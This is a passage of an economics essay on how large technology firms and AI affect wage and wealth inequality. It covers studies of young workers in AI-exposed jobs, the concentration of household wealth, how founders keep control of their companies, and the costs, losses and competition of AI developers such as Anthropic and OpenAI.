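This is a large effect, but the figure of 50% to 70% covers only gaps between groups, so it leaves out the growing gap between, say, two male graduates of the same age. The comparison also misses anything that raised or lowered all wages together, which Acemoglu and Restrepo have to work out from their model. And labour's share can fall in an industry for reasons other than automation, such as a shift of sales to superstar firms. The result holds after controls for market power, imports and the decline of unions, but these are hard to measure well.

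Imports directly caused some of the decline in middle-paid work. Acemoglu, Autor and co-authors estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, many of them in middle-paid factory work.

Even if the highest estimate of automation's effect is correct, large technology firms are not the main cause of that effect. Japanese and European companies such as Fanuc and ABB are among the biggest makers of factory robots, and Google didn't exist until 1998. Microsoft is more plausibly responsible for some of the effect, because spreadsheets and word processors took over much clerical work. But without Microsoft, offices would probably have bought similar programs from Lotus and WordPerfect.

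### Pay gaps between firms

A firm can also affect inequality through what it pays. Jae Song, David Price and co-authors (2019) used Social Security records to follow American earnings from 1981 to 2013. They found that about two thirds of the rise in earnings inequality was between firms, and the rest was between people at the same firm.

Song and co-authors found that pay gaps between firms had widened mostly because of a change in who worked where. High earners had become more likely to work at high-paying firms and alongside other high earners. The extra pay that the same worker would get by moving to a more generous firm had not grown much, so the widening was mostly not due to superstar firms sharing their profits with their staff while other firms fell behind.

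Outsourcing can shift pay inequality from within firms to between them. A software company might have 90 engineers on $200,000 and 10 cleaners on $40,000. If it moves the cleaners to a contractor at the same pay, inequality within the company disappears and a large gap in average pay opens between the two firms, though nobody's income has changed. In practice, outsourced workers often lose pay. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found that outsourcing lowered the pay of German cleaners, guards and canteen staff by about 10% to 15%.

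John Haltiwanger, Henry Hyatt and James Spletzer found that most of the rise in inequality between 1996 and 2018 came from widening gaps between industries, and that about 30 of roughly 300 industries accounted for nearly all of that part. Some of these industries were high-paying, including software and computer services, and others were low-paying, such as restaurants and large shops. Very large firms added many jobs in both kinds.

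This evidence links the technology industry to inequality more directly than most other evidence, but it fits poorly with the idea that technology firms matter because they hire so few people. High-tech industries increased inequality partly by hiring more people at high pay. Restaurants and shops contributed at the low-pay end, where the large technology firms, except perhaps Amazon, have no obvious role.

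### The narrowing of wage gaps after 2020

American wage gaps then narrowed unexpectedly. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that by 2023 the gap between high-paid workers (90th percentile) and low-paid workers (10th percentile) had shrunk by about a third of the amount it had grown since 1980. Pay rose fastest for young workers without a degree, and it rose more in states where employers were short of staff.

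They attribute this mainly to competition between employers. After the pandemic, low-paid workers became more willing to leave for a better offer, which corresponds to a rise in η in the earlier formula for employers' power over pay. If η rises from 3 to 4, the most profitable wage for the employer rises from 75% to 80% of what an additional worker produces, with no change in technology.

Part of the narrowing has lasted. Civitas Outlook reported in June 2026 that real wages had grown more since 2019 for low-wage workers than for high-wage workers. But most of those gains came when employers were desperate for staff. The Atlanta Fed's wage tracker shows that by mid-2025 pay was growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter, the reverse of the pattern a few years earlier.

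The large technology firms' sales grew strongly throughout this period. For a few years, a tight job market outweighed any effect those firms had on wages.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Earlier automation mostly replaced factory and clerical tasks. Language models can do parts of many better-paid office jobs, so the workers at risk are often different from those who lost out after 1980.

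The most discussed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Software development and customer service ranked high.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It rose by 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

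The losses came from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or be laid off, and their base pay changed little relative to that of other workers. The overall effect on employment was small because this age group made up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

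Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the shortfall. Their best reason to suspect it did comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly work on tasks with it. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, and adjusting for remote work reduces it only slightly.

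Education is a more serious problem, because most exposed jobs require a degree. Adjusting for this cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18% to 9%. Perhaps the job market for graduates worsened for some other reason, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these possibilities.

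The gap also looks much smaller in national data. In the payroll records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 13 points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was 2 points and not statistically significant. The two sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, according to a summary by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

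Other government records support the larger effect. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used employers' reports to compare industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the AI explanation, since few companies had reorganised any work around chatbots by early 2023. Some of the trends also seem to have begun around the start of the pandemic.

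### Why the Danish study found no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, had data on whether each employer had actually adopted AI, which the American studies lacked. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

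Chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours through December 2024, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. In an earlier version of *Large Language Models*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects above 1% and reported that chatbots saved users only about 3% of their working time on average. Most users say they spend the saved time on other tasks at work.

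Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against the view that AI caused the decline in either country.

The study isn't conclusive, partly because its comparison group used AI too. Even at workplaces with no policy of encouraging chatbots, about 40% of workers had tried them on the job. Like the robot studies, it would miss hiring cuts at firms that lost customers to rivals with AI. An employer that hasn't adopted AI might also hold off on hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work soon.

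The data also end before companies began to use AI agents widely, while the American shortfall kept growing through mid-2026. Finding no effect from the chatbots of 2024 is weak evidence about systems that can complete a day's programming unaided.

Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, often into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points more for those who switched than for other employed people, but too few switched to move the average. They may also have been more ambitious to begin with.

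### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, covers workers of every age. If white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 growth path, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, rather than the actual 31.9 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll data, the main cause is reduced hiring rather than more layoffs.

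The missing 1.5 million jobs equal about 1% of American employment. Any estimate of how many were lost to AI is a guess, and the researchers also point to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. The figure also depends on how fast white-collar employment is assumed to have grown otherwise. The gap would disappear if growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than before the pandemic anyway, perhaps because the workforce was growing more slowly.

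The decline also began too early for AI to have started it. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) puts the peak in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' earlier *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts it in the month of the release. AI could still be why employment hasn't recovered. These sectors have continued to produce more with fewer people, as we would expect from automation, but also from firms still shedding surplus staff.

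Few of the missing jobs are middle-paid as the older research defined the term. They are in finance, information and professional services, which employ many well-paid graduates. If AI is responsible, it may be narrowing the gap between graduates and everyone else while making it harder for young graduates to start their careers.

### AI at work and small payrolls are different causes

The shortfall among young workers hardly shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. The cause, whatever it is, operates at banks, insurers and other ordinary employers, so the small payrolls of the large technology firms can't explain the shortfall. If Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia doubled their staff by hiring only in the United States, they would add jobs equal to less than half a percent of American employment, and an insurer that uses software to process claims would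 still have no reason to hire more trainees.

Technology firms contribute to this by selling AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with three kinds of worker. Some do work that AI can replace, such as routine coding or customer service. Others do work needed to build AI, such as machine-learning engineering. The rest, such as nurses, do neither.

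In the model, replaceable workers can't earn more than it costs to have AI do the same job, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Nurses' pay rises in line with the whole economy, and engineers' pay rises faster. While AI is spreading, the ratio of engineers' pay to replaceable workers' pay is proportional to A^(1/c), where A is AI's productivity and c is the engineers' share of the cost of making AI. If c is one half, doubling A quadruples the ratio. No such change has appeared in the payroll records so far, perhaps because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut anyone's pay.

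Jackson and Kanik also model a market in which one company controls AI. The monopolist charges more than competing sellers would, so other firms use less AI and replace fewer workers. Replaceable workers' wages fall by less than they would under competition, but the economy as a whole produces less.

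## How company profits become household wealth

Shareholders own whatever a company has left after paying its staff, its suppliers and its taxes. But most of the value of their shares comes from profits that the company hasn't earned yet. Suppose a company will make $10 billion over the next year and pay all of it to its shareholders, who want a return of 8% a year. If they expect profit to grow by 3% a year for good, the company is worth $200 billion. At that price the payout gives them 5% and growth gives them the other 3%. If they come to expect growth of 5%, they need a payout of only 3%, and $10 billion is 3% of $333 billion. In general,

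value = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors raise their valuation of a company by $130 billion in a day, a founder who owns a tenth of it becomes $13 billion richer that day, even if wages and next year's profit stay the same.

| Required return | Value at 3% growth | Value at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $200bn | $333bn |
| 7% | $250bn | $500bn |
| 6% | $333bn | $1,000bn |

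The required return depends partly on interest rates, because investors accept less from shares when bonds pay little. A fall from 8% to 6% raises the price as much as the faster growth does, but it doesn't bring the founder any more money from the company. The payouts are the same as before, and other people would simply pay more for them. Lower rates also help fast-growing companies most. A fall from 8% to 7% adds 25% to the value of the slower company and 50% to the value of the faster one. (In practice, analysts assume high growth for a decade or two and a lower rate after that, which makes the swings smaller.)

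Elon Musk's fortune shows how quickly this can happen. Early in 2026 it was $668 billion, according to CBS News. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports that Musk became the world's first trillionaire in June, when SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, began trading on the stock market. The gain of more than $330 billion is over half of what the six large technology firms earned in the whole of 2025. Most of it must have come from a rise in the price of shares Musk already owned.

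### Who owns American wealth

The main evidence on who owns what is a survey the Federal Reserve conducts every three years. The Fed published the 2025 results in October 2026 in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*. Barr drew on them in his November speech, and the table gives the figures as EconoTimes reported them. The second column uses estimates from the Fed's quarterly Distributional Financial Accounts, as reported by Beren (2026) in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*.

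| Share of household wealth | Survey, 2025 | Quarterly accounts, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | about 17% | 15% |
| Top 1% | about 33% | 32.5% |
| Top 10% | nearly 75% | 68.9% |
| Between the middle and the top 10% | about 25% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | about 2% | 2.3% |

A household needed $16.3 million to be in the top 1%, while the median household had about $215,000. Barr also estimated, roughly, that the 400 richest people held 4% of all wealth, up from 3% in 2022. (In July, Barr had put the top tenth's share at only 59%. Wealth shares don't move that far in four months, so the July figure must use a different definition.)

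The two columns differ mainly in which assets they include. Batty, Bricker and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States* that the quarterly accounts start from national totals for each kind of asset and use the survey to divide them among households. The totals include annuities, insurance and traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income in retirement. The survey doesn't directly measure these assets, which are spread much more evenly than company shares. Including them lowered the top tenth's share by about 2 percentage points in the 2010s.

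Private businesses probably explain some of the remaining gap. In the survey, owners say what their business would sell for, and their answers add up to about one and a half times the value of unincorporated businesses in the national totals. Since rich households own most private businesses, the higher valuation makes wealth look more concentrated.

The quarterly figures are also partly a forecast, because Federal Reserve statisticians extrapolate every quarter after the latest survey, according to the release notes in the *Distributional Financial Accounts*. The mid-2026 estimates came out before the 2025 survey did, so they are still projected from the 2022 survey.

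The survey's summary describes wealth inequality as "little changed" since 2022. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) disputes this. Median wealth rose by 2%, well within the margin of error, but the median among the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 to $1,700. Either way, the summary has little bearing on technology founders, because the survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans to protect their privacy. Batty and colleagues adjust for this omission in the quarterly accounts.

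Batty and colleagues estimate that the top 1% held 23.6% of wealth in 1989 and 31% in 2020. Holdings in listed and private businesses were the largest cause of the increase. The richest tenth owned more than 80% of corporate shares in 1989 and 88% in 2020.

Rising share prices increase inequality even if nobody buys or sells anything, because the top 1% own about 51% of shares and funds. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A 10% rise in all share prices would increase the top 1%'s share of wealth by roughly 0.6 percentage points. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent increase mainly to three years of stock market gains.

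### How much of top wealth comes from technology

Nine of the ten richest Americans on Forbes magazine's 2025 list owed their wealth to technology firms, if Tesla and SpaceX count as such. The exception was the investor Warren Buffett. Technology is much less prominent among billionaires as a whole. Of the roughly 3,000 that Forbes counted worldwide that year, about 13% had made their money in technology, slightly fewer than in finance.

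Those nine Americans together had about $0.9 trillion in 2022 and $2 trillion in 2025. The whole list of 400 went from $4 trillion to $6.6 trillion, so the nine account for about two fifths of the increase. Technology shares were unusually cheap in 2022, but starting from 2021 gives much the same answer. The figure still somewhat overstates technology's part, because picking the nine from the 2025 list favours people whose shares did best. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, was well outside the top ten in 2022.

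The economist Gabriel Zucman told the New York Times in April 2026 that 19 households had added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, according to the blog post *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026), which quotes the Times article.

But the top 1% is over a million households that together hold nearly $60 trillion, and the nine fortunes are only about 3% of that. Most of these households are not technology founders, though they may own technology shares.

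A rough calculation gives an idea of how much those shares matter. The six large technology firms were worth about $20 trillion at the end of 2025. Suppose the top 1% owned half of that and other American households owned the rest. Without the six firms, the top 1% would have had about $50 trillion of $160 trillion in household wealth, or 31%, instead of $60 trillion of $180 trillion, or 33%.

So the six firms directly account for roughly 2 points of the approximately 9-point rise since 1989. The calculation leaves out Tesla, Oracle and the private AI companies, and it assumes that no other firms would have earned the profits instead. It also ignores foreign shareholders, and accounting for them would make the effect a little smaller.

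### How founders keep control

Founders can often sell or give away most of a company without losing control of it, because some shares carry more votes than others. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everybody else's have one, a founder with 13.5% of the shares has 61% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet while owning a much smaller fraction of the shares. This is common in technology but not universal. Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of Nvidia, and his shares carry no extra votes.

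Whoever controls a company decides what happens to its profits. Meta's division for virtual reality and related devices lost more than $70 billion between 2020 and 2025. Some shareholders objected, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg.

American tax law also encourages founders to keep their shares. They owe tax on the rise in value only when they sell, and if they keep the shares until they die, their heirs owe no income tax on the earlier gains. A founder who wants cash can borrow against the shares without selling them.

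The ownership structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public separates wealth from control even further. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the choice of directors. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder with $10 billion of shares would keep $2 billion, but the founders' joint vote would still be 50.1%. That vote lapses only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

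If the founders keep these pledges, much less of Anthropic's value will end up as their families' wealth, but the record of earlier pledges is not encouraging. In 2010, dozens of rich Americans signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that of the original signers still alive, only one couple had given away that much.

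### Business owners outside technology

Income data provide the best evidence against a technology-centred view of the rich. In "Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century" (2019), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick used tax records to link 11 million American firms to their owners. They found that a large part of top incomes came from pass-through businesses. A typical business owned by someone in the top 0.1% of earners was a regional firm with $20 million in sales and 100 employees, such as a car dealer or a drinks distributor. Owners in the rest of the top 1% more often had a medical practice or a consultancy with one office.

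Most of these owners also worked in their businesses. To measure how much profits depended on them, Smith and his co-authors studied firms whose owners retired or died unexpectedly before old age. Profits fell by about three quarters compared with similar firms. They concluded that most pass-through profit is a return to the owner's skill, contacts and effort. A sudden death also disrupts a business in other ways, so three quarters may be too high, but the retirement results support the same conclusion.

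Car dealers and surgeons don't sell to the whole world at almost no extra cost, so the winner-take-all account explains little about them. They also far outnumber technology founders.

The finding is less informative about wealth, because profits that depend on the owner are hard to sell. Suppose a consultant makes $1 million a year from her firm, and three quarters of that would vanish if she left. A buyer who pays ten times the remaining profit would give her $2.5 million. Someone who receives $1 million a year from shares in the $200 billion company from the start of this section owns $20 million of stock. This is probably one reason technology is much more prominent among the largest fortunes than among high incomes.

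### Pensions and index funds

Large technology firms also have millions of small shareholders. About 58% of American families owned some shares in 2022, mostly through retirement accounts and funds. An index fund that tracks the S&P 500 has about a third of its money in the six large technology firms, so a family with $30,000 in such a fund has around $10,000 in them. If the six firms doubled in value, the family would gain about $10,000, while a founder with $100 billion of shares in one of them would gain $100 billion.

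Most families have too little in shares for their holdings to change the overall distribution of wealth much. Households between the median and the top tenth own only 17% of publicly traded shares by value, according to EconoTimes. Their main asset is usually a house, and houses have gained less value than businesses.

Pension funds spread share ownership more widely, but their members do not always receive the gains. An employee whose own retirement account holds Nvidia shares gets the whole benefit when the price rises. A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so if the fund's shares do well, the retiree receives the same amount and the employer can usually pay in less. Part of the gain on a teachers' pension fund therefore goes to taxpayers, who fund the employer's contributions.

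Index funds have concentrated voting power while spreading ownership. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage roughly a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company and cast most of the votes attached to those shares. The profits still belong to the funds' investors.

### Why share prices rose

Higher profits are only part of the reason why shares have become so valuable. Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, estimated what drove the value of American companies between 1989 and 2017. After inflation, it grew by 7.2% a year per person, which adds up to a sevenfold rise. They divide the growth among four causes:

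| Cause | Part of the increase |
|---|---|
| Shareholders received a larger share of what companies produced | 40% |
| The economy grew | 25% |
| Investors demanded less compensation for risk | 21% |
| Interest rates fell | 14% |

Shareholders made their extra gains mainly at the expense of workers. From 1952 to 1988, share values grew only a third as much, and economic growth explains all of that increase.

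A modest shift of income from workers to shareholders can raise profits substantially, because profits are small compared with wages. If a company's value added is $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $10 to shareholders, shifting $5 this way cuts pay by about 8% and raises profit by 50%.

This is some of the strongest evidence that the fall in labour's share made shareholders richer, but it doesn't identify what caused the fall. Weaker unions, automation and superstar firms would all have the same effect on share prices. The estimates also depend a good deal on how long investors in the model expect a change in profits to last, and they stop in 2017, before the large technology firms made most of their present profits.

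The last two causes, which together make up 35%, raised the price of a given stream of profits without increasing the profits themselves. They made existing owners richer on paper, while younger people had to pay more for the same future income. Falling interest rates can't explain the most recent gains, because shares reached record prices even after rates rose sharply in 2022 and remained well above their earlier lows. Higher profits and expectations about AI are better explanations.

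### Automation and the return on wealth

Wealth could also become more concentrated without dominant firms, if automation raises the return on capital. In many standard models this effect is temporary, because a higher return leads people to save more, the extra capital pushes the return back down, and workers eventually get the benefit through higher wages.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, change one assumption. In their model, families sometimes lose a fortune, for example because heirs spend it. Saving then never grows enough to bring the return all the way back down, and

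return on wealth − discount rate = p × σ × capital's share of income

The discount rate measures how impatient people are, p is the yearly chance that a family loses its fortune, and σ (sigma) measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending. Capital's share is measured after depreciation. If p is 4%, σ is 2 and automation raises capital's share from 25% to 35%, the gap on the left grows from 2% to 2.8%. Fortunes that survive then grow by 1.4% a year instead of 1%. The difference is small in any one year, but it compounds in the few fortunes that survive for a very long time.

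When Moll and colleagues fit a fuller version of the model to the United States since 1980, automation explains about 75% of the rise in inequality among the highest incomes. They measure this inequality by how slowly the number of people falls as income rises. If all incomes followed the model's curve, the top 1%'s share of income would have risen from about 12% to 20%.

The 75% depends on two disputed numbers. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation to match the whole fall in labour's share of income, so they attribute none of it to unions or market power. They also compare their result with Piketty, Saez and Zucman's estimates of top incomes. If Auten and Splinter are right that top incomes rose much less, the model predicts too large a rise.

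Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980, even as safe interest rates fell. Benzell and colleagues had argued, in support of their bottleneck model, that falling interest rates seem to be a problem for any theory in which returns rise. Moll and colleagues reply that rich families hold mostly businesses and shares rather than government bonds. This seems a fair reply, although some of the higher return on businesses could be monopoly profit rather than a reward for capital in general.

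A newer model, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), shows who loses when returns go to people who already have assets. In one scenario, automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%. Low-skilled households with little wealth still consume less than they would without automation, because their wages are lower and they own almost nothing that gains in value. A tax high enough to stop automation would help them, but it would also eliminate the entire increase in total consumption and capital.

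### Profits from abroad

Large technology firms sell nearly everywhere, but their shareholders live mostly in a few rich countries. The six firms make roughly half of their sales outside the United States, and foreigners own about a fifth of American shares. If profits are proportional to sales, about $300 billion of the firms' $604 billion in profit for 2025 came from abroad, and about $120 billion of the total belonged to foreign shareholders. American shareholders therefore received a net amount of around $180 billion from the rest of the world, or 0.6% of American GDP. The true figure could be quite different, since firms may earn more per dollar of sales at home. Records of foreign ownership are also unreliable because they often list the country where a fund is registered, such as Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands, rather than where its investors live.

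Most of the foreign owners are also in rich countries. India has several hundred million WhatsApp users, more than any other country, but Indian households own very few shares in Meta.

Norway shares the gains much more evenly. Its government invests the country's oil revenue in companies around the world through a fund whose largest holdings include Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple. The fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. It helps to pay for public services, so even Norwegians who own no shares themselves benefit when American technology firms do well.

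Ownership abroad can also come from a single lucky investment. In 2001 Naspers, a South African newspaper and television company, paid about $32 million for almost half of Tencent, then a small Chinese messaging firm. Tencent became one of the most valuable companies in Asia, and Naspers is still its largest shareholder, through a Dutch subsidiary. South African pension funds own shares in Naspers, so some of the profit from Tencent's video games goes to them.

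## Whether companies that sell AI follow the same pattern

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums on *training* a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, as with any program. But unlike a spreadsheet, which runs on the customer's own computer, a large AI model usually runs on expensive chips that the developer rents. Each answer uses chip time and electricity, so a customer who asks ten times as many questions costs roughly ten times as much to serve.

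### How much of the cost is fixed

The best public figures come from Anthropic's filing to go public. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of the computing went on research and development, and less than a third served customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, before share-based pay and some other non-cash costs.

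| Use of each $100 of revenue, January–June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers | at most $18 |
| Other computing, mostly for research and training | at least $36 |
| Staff, sales and everything else | about $35 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $10 |

If computing is the only cost that grows with use, and an extra answer costs as much as the average one, Anthropic's markup is at least 5.5, slightly above the invented booking-software company's 5. The true figure is probably lower, because some customers buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which take a cut. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cut as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If those cuts came to $10 of every $100 of revenue, the markup would be about 3.6.

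Running costs alone don't make AI a low-margin business. AI differs more from ordinary software in its research costs. A company that wrote a good accounting program in 2000 could sell it for years with modest updates, whereas an AI model can fall behind within months, and its developer then has to pay to develop another.

If Anthropic's sales had doubled at the same prices while research and other costs stayed the same, its adjusted profit would have risen from $10 to about $46 of every $100 in sales. Sales rose by 47% in the third quarter, but spending on computing rose by 77%, to $9.9 billion. Computing rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

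The economist John Sutton explained in "Sunk Costs and Market Structure" (1991) that when companies compete on quality, a bigger market gives each of them a reason to spend more, so the market may never have room for many sellers.

Serving customers can also become more expensive as sales grow, a problem ordinary software companies rarely have. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones.

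### What the losses mean

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). On an adjusted basis, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent 85 cents. The gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through partners.

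Anthropic's operating loss is weak evidence that its business is unprofitable. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which the company would have made an operating profit. If its short-term computing contracts cost just 13% more than long-term ones would have, that extra expense would also equal the entire loss. OpenAI's loss is far too large for items like these to explain.

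Neither company yet earns the kind of profit the winner-take-all account describes. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters. High revenue means customers value the product, but most of the money has gone to suppliers and staff.

Early losses don't rule out large profits later. Amazon lost about $3 billion in total before its first profitable year, 2003. Anthropic has used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, by Mowshowitz's count. It could also increase its profit immediately by cutting research, which uses at least twice as much computing as its customers do. But customers would soon leave for better models unless its rivals cut their research too.

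Anthropic's future profits also depend on how fast it grows, because it has promised suppliers about $895 billion. On the schedule MarketWatch gives, about $70 billion is due by September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. For computing to stay at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of $200 billion a year, three times the present rate.

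Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in the past year, so a further tripling is quite possible. But in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes the company's warning that its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use and that much of it is "not subject to long-term contractual commitments". By contrast, Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of its largest computing contracts, so it would still owe most of that money if customers left.

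### The case for concentration

In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition between AI developers but think the industry's costs may eventually leave only a few of them. One reason is that a single model can write code, translate letters and summarise contracts, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many markets. A company that sells only translation would have to recover the cost of an equally good model from translation alone.

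Developers also need chips, data and expert researchers, all of which are scarce. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, adds that developers have a growing incentive to combine with companies that supply these inputs and companies that sell consumer products. Google already designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and owns products with billions of users. A developer with its own chips can avoid paying much of Nvidia's profit margin.

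User feedback may also help the leading AI companies, as it does in search. When a programmer accepts one of a model's suggestions and rejects another, the company that developed the model learns which was better.

The most novel argument is that AI can speed up AI research. Barr, who draws on Korinek and Vipra, thinks this could give the leading companies an advantage without precedent in computing. If one developer is three months ahead and both improve at the same speed, the lead stays at three months. If the leader's better model makes its research 10% faster than its rival's, the lead grows to 4.2 months after a year, and at 50% faster it grows to nine months. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic treats this kind of self-improvement as the core of its business plan and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

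But a leader gets this advantage only if it uses its best model before anyone else can. Once it puts the model on sale, rivals can use it in their own research, and if it holds the model back, it gives up revenue. Researchers also change employers and take ideas with them. How fast the lead grows depends on how quickly knowledge spreads, which nobody has measured well.

### Rivals, switching and free models

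A good deal of Korinek and Vipra's own evidence points against concentration. A machine-written wiki entry on the paper, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, mentions a newcomer that reached the top ranks in 17 months, and prices that resemble those under *Bertrand competition*, in which two companies selling the same thing undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost.

An AI developer that set its price equal to marginal cost would have nothing left for research. In the breakdown above, work that brings in $100 would bring in only $18. Two companies with identical models could not both survive for long at that price, so fierce competition might end with a single seller. To avoid that outcome, developers need models that differ enough for each to charge some customers more than the cost of serving them.

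Many business customers can easily switch to another AI model, often by changing only a few lines of code. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become less good relative to OpenAI's and others', which suggests that customers react to quality. Customers may find it harder to leave once AI agents handle their files, permissions and daily routines.

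The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and seven cents by October 2024. Developers make up for the lower prices by selling newer models and much more usage. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, only about 3% of its sales.

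*Open-weight* models, which anyone may download and run, also limit what developers can charge. The best of them in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models ("How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", December 2026). Any cloud company can offer such a model, so its price should settle close to the cost of chips and power. Developers of closed models can then charge extra only for greater capability, reliability or convenience.

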